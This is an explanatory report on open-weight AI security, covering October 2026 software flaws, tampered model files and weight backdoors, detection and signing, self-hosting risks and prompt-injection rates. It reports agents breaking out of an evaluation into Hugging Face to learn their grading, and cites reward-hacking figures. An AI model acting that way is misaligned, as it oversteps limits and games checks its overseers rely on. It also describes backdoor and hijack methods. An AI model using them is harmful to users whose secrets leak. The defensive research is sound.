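In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, closed models working through tasks by themselves, reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Nobody had wanted them to attack the company. A developer that keeps its weights private can still cause serious harm if it controls its systems badly.

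### "Black October"

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed an unusual number of serious flaws in widely used software. People in the security industry and on online forums began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* found that the main disclosures had led to very different amounts of harm.

| What was at risk | Fix or containment | Known attacks by early November |
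|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language used on about 70% of websites ("PHP2Shell") | 21 October | Very many attempts, and at least 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, a compression tool built into other software | 21 October | The US government listed the flaw as exploited, but few details are public |
| Plex, a program for home media servers | Early August | Criminals installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
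| GitLab, a service where teams store code | 21 October | None reported for the worst flaw, but attackers tried to use an earlier one |
| Website certificates from the company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

PHP2Shell caused the most alarm. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes it as two flaws that let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. The security company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026), a Russian summary of the month's most dangerous flaws.

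Far fewer attempts succeeded. An exploit that works on one PHP server usually fails on another, because its details depend on how the owner has set up the server. Hacktron reported that the security firm Wiz hadn't seen any complete successes in the systems it monitors. The best-documented campaign took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

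Attacks began before the fix was ready. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and couldn't tell how the attacker had learned the details so early. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that someone had leaked them before the patch came out. After the fix, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67% in a week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

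In PHP2Shell, the known use of AI was by defenders. A researcher at the firm Calif used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws, and Google's Wiz found them with in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had managed to build one.

No published account of the October attacks names an open-weight model as the tool used. Dream Research, which reported the firewall campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The Plex attackers did not need an open-weight model, because somebody had published a description of the flaws the day before the attacks began. Plex had fixed the flaws more than two months earlier.

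The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* noted that a rise in vulnerability disclosures doesn't mean attacks have risen. Disclosures increase when defenders find and fix more flaws, even if attackers do nothing new.

### One exploit, five models

Hacktron used PHP2Shell for something close to a marginal-risk comparison. It gave five models the same working exploit and asked each to adapt it to a differently configured server that the model could reach only over HTTP. An attacker would have to repeat this work for each new kind of target.

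| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3.5 hours | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 hours | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Worked on a local copy, failed on the real target | More than 20 hours | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Failed at the first stage | Almost 19 hours | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Failed at the first stage | More than 20 hours | $4 |

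Hacktron suggests this gap may be one reason so few attacks succeeded. The researchers who could adapt the exploit quickly had vetted access to closed models, while criminals mostly had to use open ones. The table covers a single target with one result per model, so it can't show how often each model would succeed. Hacktron uses restricted closed models in its own work and expects the gap to narrow.

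GLM-5.3's failure here is consistent with its success against Firefox. Everyone who installs a given version of Firefox on the same system gets nearly the same program, so the model could practise on an exact copy as often as needed. A PHP server's settings are chosen by its owner, and an attacker has to infer them from outside. GLM-5.3 could make the exploit work on a copy it controlled, but not on a server it was unable to inspect.

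People can do this work too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*, someone in a public challenge broke into a vulnerable PHP server within about 20 hours, four days after the fix came out. For an expert like that, an open-weight model may save time without making a new kind of attack possible.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

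Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has made the best-known case that critics exaggerate the danger of open-weight models in cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, many people warned about what would happen once an open-weight model matched it. In "Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering", Lambert summed up their argument as a worry that the world's digital infrastructure wouldn't be ready in time. But he found this worry harder to dismiss than earlier ones about GPT-4, because the risk to software was less hypothetical.

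In the autumn he went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached the level people had warned about, yet more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but that this would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in danger.

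After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and collected the warnings he had been answering. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would have a large supply of unfixed flaws. Lambert considers that last warning more reasonable than the others.

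Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and noted that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies write and update software. He also gives more credit to those in the AI safety community who predicted a period of instability but not collapse. Epoch AI's Firefox result didn't change his mind, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

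A weakness in Lambert's comparison is that selected defenders had already spent months looking for flaws with Mythos when GLM-5.3 appeared. A quiet September after months of repairs doesn't show that April would have been quiet if Mythos's weights had been public from the start, because attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time as defenders. *Claude Mythos #2*, by thezvi, gave this risk as the reason for restricting the model when the restrictions began.

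GLM-5.3 also matched Mythos Preview only on some exploit tests, so it is an imperfect substitute. Lambert says his opponents have made a prediction that evidence can prove wrong, but "could be severe" specifies neither a date nor an amount of harm. A few hundred extra break-ins would be consistent with both his forecast and Anthropic's. The events of the autumn are evidence against the strongest version of the warning, in which such a model soon brings down essential services, because people would have noticed that regardless of what software the attackers had used.

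### How much the lack of evidence can show

Detecting an attack is much easier than finding out which model helped. A hospital knows when its computers stop working, but if the attacker used a self-hosted model, no AI company has a record of the requests, and the break-in may look the same as one carried out without AI. De Gregorio notes that users can also remove any watermark that might identify the model's output.

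Public reports are therefore likely to overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that use closed models. Without a company's records, investigators usually depend on luck or on an attacker's mistake. OALABS identified the models in its case because it obtained the hacker's files. CERT-UA identified Qwen because LameHug had to contact the model over the internet.

A simple calculation shows how much a lack of cases can rule out. If investigators identify the model in a fraction d of attacks, and each attack is independent, then the chance that they identify none out of n attacks is:

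chance of no known case = (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose investigators can identify a self-hosted model in 2% of the attacks that use one. If there have been 50 such attacks, the chance of no known case is 36%, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence against that many attacks. If there have been 200, the chance is below 2%. But if investigators can identify the model only 0.5% of the time, even 200 attacks would leave no known case 37% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, and it is probably lower for skilled attackers, who make fewer mistakes. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, expects states to train models such as GLM and Kimi further for hacking, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. States that did this would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

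The evidence also covers a short period. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported that in April 2024, University of Illinois researchers found GPT-4 could exploit most of a set of 15 published flaws, while the open models they tested couldn't exploit any. The open models Forescout tested in 2025 still did badly. A lack of attacks in those years is therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only nine weeks when Lambert wrote his second article.

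Investigators can easily take longer than that to uncover an attack. One incident that people discussed as part of Black October was a break-in at the makers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper. According to The Daily Dot, the attackers had been tampering with the company's update servers between April and July.

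## Can a downloaded model have been tampered with?

Attackers can tamper with a downloaded model, just as they tampered with AOMEI Backupper's update servers to reach people who trusted its maker. Some older model files can run an attacker's program as soon as a user loads them. Others load normally but contain a backdoor in the weights. Developers have largely solved the loading problem with a safer file format, but nobody has a test that can rule out a backdoor, so users have to rely heavily on knowing where a file came from.

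### From the developer to the user

Suppose a company wants a version of Qwen small enough for its laptops. Alibaba trains the model, stores the weights and uploads them to Hugging Face. A hobbyist downloads and compresses them, then uploads the result under another name. A company employee copies the compressed model to an internal server, and the laptops load it from there.

An intruder at Alibaba could change the weights before anyone outside the company had seen them. The intruder would need only a compromised account, development system or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An internal company server has the same weakness, so models a company builds for itself are also at risk.

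TrendAI's *Exploiting trust in open source AI* describes the vetting of uploads on Hugging Face and GitHub as minimal. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could sometimes register the old name and upload a different model to the same address. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement. Hugging Face itself is also a target; OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026.

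Tampering is easiest for a hobbyist who uploads a compressed copy of a model, because compressed weights are supposed to differ from the original and the changes raise no suspicion. The same is true of the thousands of abliterated models, which have been altered to stop them from refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* calls abliteration the most popular reason for downloading altered weights without checking them.

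A model file can also contain more than weights. GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers, includes a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. An attacker could hide instructions in the template without changing any weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of such tampering on 18 models from seven families.

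### Files that run code when someone loads them

Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, which has long used a format called Pickle for saving data. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Python follows them as it loads the file, before anyone uses the model, so the file's author can do anything that the person loading it has permission to do.

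Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores a model's numbers without executable instructions. The file starts with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program just copies them into memory, though an attacker could still exploit a flaw in that program.

Safetensors protects only the weights, though. Some models with unusual designs come with their own Python code, and a user who allows that code to run is again trusting whoever wrote it.

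Attackers have used hostile model files. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code, although some may have come from researchers testing the site's defences. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on the site and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's figures are a poor measure of how many attacks there were, because a scanner also flags harmless files that use a function an attacker could misuse.

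A scanner reads the instructions in a Pickle file without running them and looks for dangerous functions. It catches careless attacks and known tricks. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because their files were packed in an unusual way and partly damaged. The harmful code still worked because Python ran it before reaching the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and improved the scanner, but attackers can still look for other gaps.

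F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, warns against treating a hosting site's scan as a guarantee that a model is safe. It advises companies to avoid Pickle files from sources they don't trust, choose formats such as Safetensors and try out new models on an isolated machine.

### A backdoor made of ordinary numbers

Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor consists of ordinary weight values, which the loading program copies into memory with the rest of the model.

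Researchers knew about such backdoors years before ChatGPT came out in 2022. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces them to 2013, when Geigel hid one in a small neural network. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained an image model, BadNets, that recognised ordinary stop signs but mistook one with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour.

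By 2026 planting a backdoor had become cheap. In an October project that cost less than $50, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for letting a model write code and run commands. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model ran a hidden command that sent the coding project's passwords and keys to the researchers. The backdoor worked on all 50 prompts that contained the trigger, and the model behaved correctly on 50 ordinary prompts.

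Fifty prompts is a small test. A backdoor that misfired on one in 20 ordinary prompts would still pass it about 8% of the time. But ProjectDiscovery got similar results in repeated runs on a smaller Qwen model, which chose the right action on 99% to 100% of ordinary prompts. The hidden command also fetched its instructions from a web address, so whoever controlled the address could have changed the attack months after a company installed the model.

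ProjectDiscovery sells security products, so it had a reason to make the danger look serious, but others have found similar results. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, spent under $100 and about an hour making a model write code that attackers could take over, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

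### BadEngram: changing one weight in five thousand

Some recent models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it reads. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor in the part of the model that uses this memory.

They chose Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026 with 176 billion weights. They changed 32.8 million of those, or 0.019%, all in the connections between the memory and the rest of the model. The trigger was a meaningless string of characters, and its purpose was to switch off the model's refusals. The researchers then used two standard sets of harmful requests to count how often the model gave real help:

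| Requests | Original model, with trigger | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115) | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

Fogel and colleagues trained a separate altered model for each set. The model for AdvBench also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference few users would notice.

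The backdoor works less reliably than ProjectDiscovery's. An attacker who self-hosts the model would gain little from it, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals openly. But it could hurt an organisation that offers the model to the public, because the model would refuse properly in the organisation's tests, while an outsider who knew the phrase could often get harmful answers from it.

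In November Microsoft presented Lazarus, a technique that needs even fewer changes and no training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into one that runs an attacker's command. Neurons are the small units of calculation that make up a model, and Microsoft chose ones that the model rarely needed. The trigger can be as ordinary as the date reaching 2027.

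Microsoft had seen no attacker use Lazarus. ProjectDiscovery, Paxton-Fear and Fogel's team also built their backdoors as demonstrations. Attacks through hostile Pickle files are therefore much better documented than attacks through backdoored weights. One reason may be that a Pickle attack leaves readable instructions in the file, while a good backdoor leaves only numbers.

### Why testing a model's behaviour can't clear it

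A company could try to find a backdoor by giving the model many prompts and looking for odd responses. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possibilities is:

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years. A fourth word would multiply that by 50,000.

The calculation somewhat overstates how hard the search is, because a backdoor often responds to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's place in the prompt hardly mattered. If a million of the three-word sequences worked, a tester choosing at random would need about 125 million attempts on average, which would take 35 hours at the same speed.

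But the tester would also have to recognise the bad response. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor appeared as one wrong command during a coding task. A tester who asked the model trivia questions, or didn't connect it to any tools, might type the trigger phrase and see nothing unusual.

Some backdoors respond to something other than a specific phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security firm Aisle describes giving five open-weight models a backdoor triggered by the software project they were working on. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used the length of the input as the trigger, which a filter that looks for suspicious words would miss. In one demonstration, a model tried to email the whole conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the conversation had passed 700 tokens, according to Help Net Security's *The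 AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

Anyone who tests long conversations will set off a length trigger by accident, and a tester can catch a date trigger by moving the computer's clock forward. But testers have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker chose. In their joint advice to companies, Microsoft and NVIDIA make the general point that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

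Fine-tuning a model on clean in-house data may not remove everything harmful, though some companies hope it will. In the length experiment, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### Looking inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights can do more than send it prompts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research on a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to produce memorized text. It then picks out short pieces of that text as possible triggers and puts each one into a prompt.

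The scanner then checks how the model processes the prompt. The model's attention to a real trigger tends to be separate from its attention to the surrounding words. A real trigger also tends to make the model assign unusually high probability to the words that come next. Variations on the trigger often work too, which the scanner uses as further evidence. Finally, it produces a ranked list of suspected triggers for a person to examine.

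This avoids trying trillions of combinations, but only if the model's output contains something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose backdoor was triggered by people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment covered only one part of Microsoft's method and one model, but it suggests that the scanner will do worse when the trigger is a subject or a tone, since there is no fixed phrase to memorize. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

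Another approach is to examine the patterns of activity inside a model as it reads. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, they could separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. They could also stop the switch by suppressing some of the patterns. But they already knew the triggers, so the results are more useful for explaining how a backdoor works than for helping a company find one.

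Comparing a suspect model with its original is more promising. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to very few. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look for them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

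Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, criticised Microsoft for recommending AI auditors without publishing how often they catch a backdoor, how often they raise false alarms or what they cost. He also pointed out that an attacker could design the changes to avoid the scanner, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Both objections are fair. ProjectDiscovery and Mada planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so a comparison with the original model might reveal nothing more suspicious than the changes in an ordinary derivative.

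Even so, these methods are possible only because the weights are available. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can't scan its weights for a backdoor and has to trust the developer to do it.

### Checking a signature, step by step

Showing that a file hasn't changed is much easier than showing that it is harmless. The basic tool for detecting changes is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its hash.

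A hash on the download page is of limited use, because an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer signs the model with a secret private key. Everyone else can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

A check of a signed model works like this:

1. The developer calculates a hash for every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with the private key.
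2. The user downloads the files, the list and the signature, and gets the developer's public key from somewhere other than the download page.
3. The user's program checks the signature with the public key, which confirms that the developer signed exactly this list.
4. The program calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.
5. The model loads only if they all match.

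Fogel and colleagues built a checker of this kind and ran it on the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the original and rejected the version with their backdoor. Changing 0.019% of the weights was enough to change the hashes of the files that contained them.

If an attacker alters a file, the check in step 4 fails. If the attacker also changes the list to match the altered file, step 3 fails because the old signature isn't valid for the new list. Signing the new list with a different private key doesn't help either, as long as the user has the developer's real public key.

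The list has to cover every file that affects the model. Fogel and colleagues left the memory table untouched, so checking only that table would have missed their attack, as would checking only the rest of the model.

A signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Whether that helps depends on where the tampering took place.

| Where somebody tampers with the model | Does checking the developer's signature reveal it? |
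|---|---|
| At the developer, before signing | No, the signature is valid |
| On the hosting site | Yes |
| In a derivative | Only that the file differs from the original, as every derivative does |
| On the user's own server | Yes, if the user checks again before loading |

Many models come without a signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

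### Knowing what a derivative was made from

Users can't rely on Alibaba's signature to verify a version of Qwen that a hobbyist has compressed. The hobbyist can sign that version, which shows who made it but not whether they are trustworthy. A company that only needs a smaller model can instead download Alibaba's original, check it and do the compression itself.

When a company uses a model that someone else has modified, it needs a record of how that model was made. The software industry calls such a record a bill of materials. For a model, it would list the original model and its exact version, the data and methods used to alter it, and any software that comes with it. If researchers later found a backdoor in a popular fine-tuned version of Qwen, a company could search its records for every product that used that version or anything made from it. Without them, it might not know it was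 affected.

The accuracy of these records depends on the people who write them. On Hugging Face, uploaders themselves state which model they started from, and someone who had planted a backdoor could leave out the step that introduced it. Signing a record makes its author accountable for lies but doesn't prevent them. Working out a model's ancestry from its weights would be more reliable, but Casper and colleagues list doing so on a large scale as an unsolved problem.

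F5 Labs also recommends pinning, which means telling software to load one exact version of a model. Each change to a model's page on Hugging Face gets its own identifier. A program that loads a model by name alone will usually get the latest version, even if an attacker uploaded it. If the program specifies an identifier, it gets the version the company tested, or an error if that version has disappeared. Pinning would therefore have stopped the account-name trick that Unit 42 described. It can't help if the version was already harmful when the company chose it, and it also keeps out the developer's corrections until someone changes the setting.

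### When the original itself may be the problem

Users can confirm that a file came from the developer by checking signatures, records and pinned versions, but these checks don't show whether the developer made it carefully or honestly.

Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was asked to write an application for a US defence contractor. The model wrote more secure code for a Chinese organisation.

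That result doesn't show that Alibaba planted anything. A model can pick up associations from its training data that no one intended, and the name of a country may affect its work in ways its developer never checked. Without the training data, outsiders are unlikely to find out whether the effect was deliberate. For a contractor that uses the code, the immediate problem is the same either way, and checking that the model had a valid signature from Alibaba would not have revealed the flaws.

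## What must an organisation secure when it runs the model itself?

An organisation that runs its own model has to protect the server, limit what the model can reach, filter what goes in and out, keep records and install updates. With a hosted model, the provider does much of this. Checking that the model file is genuine doesn't replace these measures, because an attacker can still break into a badly protected server even if the model on it is genuine.

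A hypothetical company makes booking software for clinics, and its 60 programmers use a hosted coding assistant built on a closed model. The company wants to replace that model with an open-weight one on its own servers. Cybernews reported that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini they plan to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year.

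The new system has three main parts. A serving program loads the weights and answers requests from all 60 programmers. A gateway in front of it checks who sent each request and passes it to the right model. An agent program on each programmer's computer sends code and instructions to the model and carries out the commands it returns, such as opening a file or running a test.

### What the company takes over, and what it gains

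A company that runs the model itself is now responsible for work its old provider did, such as updating the serving program, making users log in, watching for misuse and running filters. It may also lose some legal protection. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Cooley, warns that companies running a model themselves may not get the indemnities that come with a hosted service, which are the provider's promises to cover certain legal claims against its customers.

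Running the model itself doesn't change the company's responsibility for deciding which files and passwords the agent program can use. If the company allowed too much access, the danger existed before the switch.

An organisation that runs the model itself will also have to do more of its own testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

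In return, the company's source code no longer goes to an AI provider with every request. Choosing a provider with servers in Europe would not have protected the code as fully. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, points out that under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can require a provider subject to US law to disclose data wherever it is stored. A company that rents its servers still depends on their owner, so a company that owns its hardware benefits most.

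The model also stays the same until the company changes it, so the company won't have to repeat its tests whenever a provider updates the model. Changing the settings, the compression or the serving program can still affect the answers, but the company chooses when to make those changes.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Researchers have reported serious flaws in many of the programs that a company might use to run a model.

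| Software | What it does | What the flaw let an attacker do | Fix or public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Serves a model to many users | Learn where data sat in the server's memory, which made it easier to run programs there with a second flaw | February 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Acts as a gateway to several models | Run commands on the server, because the program didn't check the sender's role | April 2026 |
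| NVIDIA DCGM Exporter | Reports how hot and busy the GPUs are | Crash the monitoring service without logging in | July 2026 |
| Llama Stack | Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models | Run programs on the server | October 2024 |
| Ollama | Runs models on ordinary computers | Run programs on the server | May 2024 |
| llama.cpp | Reads and runs GGUF model files | Corrupt the computer's memory with a specially made model file | Early 2024 |

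The vLLM flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, according to *vLLM 0.8.3*, an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of the company Pentest-Tools. With so many versions affected, many companies that set up vLLM during 2025 would have needed the fix.

The Llama Stack flaw came from unpacking network data in Pickle, the same format that makes some older model files dangerous. The security firm Oligo, which found the flaw, reported in November 2025 that programmers had copied similar unsafe code into other serving programs, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Meta's fix did not correct those copies, so the maintainers of each program had to make their own.

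Criminals have attacked this kind of software on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that Lumen, a network company, traced a campaign that infected more than 3,400 servers with malware called PoeLLM. The malware uses a victim's hardware to mine cryptocurrency and to look for more servers to infect. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The attackers most likely got into the LiteLLM servers through the flaw in the table, which already had a fix in April, before they began scanning widely in May. The attack would have worked whichever model the server was running.

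Many organisations update slowly. *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports data from Censys, a company that scans the internet. Censys found that 5% to 9% of the exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, moved to a newer version each month. At that rate, 57% to 74% of them would still have the old version after six months. Jenkins isn't AI software, but the booking company might well run it on the same network as its model.

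### Servers that anyone can reach

A flaw is much harder to exploit if outsiders can't connect to the server. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But it doesn't require a login. If a programmer opens it to the network for colleagues and the setting also exposes it to the internet, anyone who finds the address can use, copy or add models.

The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of models contained signs that outsiders had already gained access. On 3,091 servers, Rapid7 found entries that looked like markers, some with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address instead of a normal download site. These signs show that strangers find open servers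 and change them, but not that anyone stole data.

Other counts are much higher because they include more products or cover a longer period. SentinelOne and Censys counted about 175,000 Ollama servers over 293 days in a study published in January 2026. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which had a standard web login. Some of the others may have checked their users in another way.

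The largest count, also from Censys, covers 44 AI-related products. It rose 63%, from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. However, 113,926 of those ran n8n, a program that connects other applications and often has no model on the same machine. The increase is better evidence of how quickly people put new AI tools online than of how many models they host. The number of exposed control panels for OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, rose from two to 85,478 in less than three months.

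GPU monitoring tools can also reveal information useful to attackers. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose GPU monitoring was open to anyone (Help Net Security, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). The servers listed over 12,000 GPUs worth an estimated $100 million and showed how busy each one was, which would help a thief looking for idle hardware. Hundreds of these servers were also vulnerable to the crash described in the table.

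### How a piece of text can hijack an agent

In agent hijacking, also known as prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads. Hiding the server from the internet doesn't prevent this. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug that a customer has reported, and the report contains a passage, written by an attacker, telling the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The model receives the programmer's request and the report as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which part came from the user and train the model to respect the marks, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it outputs a command, which the agent program runs with the programmer's permissions.

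Tests of DeepSeek's models, published by CAISI in September 2025, suggested that open-weight agents are very easy to hijack. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI got a better result from GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in them. For each model, it chose the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks for every combination of task and hiding place. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

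CAISI then used a program that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. It took more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than to break the American closed models. Because this test covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

Later results from the AI safety company Gray Swan range from very good to very bad. Its tracker gave attackers up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, then:

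chance of a hijack within 15 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

By this formula, a single attempt works about 17% of the time against Nemotron and 0.16% of the time against Gemini. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent. But even at Gemini's rate, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has roughly a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, so no company should rely on the model alone.

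### Does openness or training explain the difference?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so publication alone can't make the model easier to fool. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, most likely because of how Z.ai trained it. The developer's country doesn't explain the difference well, since Nemotron is American and GLM-5.2 is Chinese.

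Closed models don't always behave well as agents either. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Irregular saw in GLM-5.3. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Several open-weight models were also among the worst.

The gap between open and closed models in CAISI's hijacking tests probably comes partly from training and partly from safeguards outside the model. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' outer safeguards switched on, and the open-weight models with none added. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between the two as supplied, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training, or how much the company could close by adding its own filters. Testing the closed models again without their outer safeguards would help answer that.

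Openness gives the attacker one advantage. Someone who knows which model the booking company uses can download it and test thousands of hostile bug reports in private, then send only the one that works. Practising on a hosted model would leave records with the provider.

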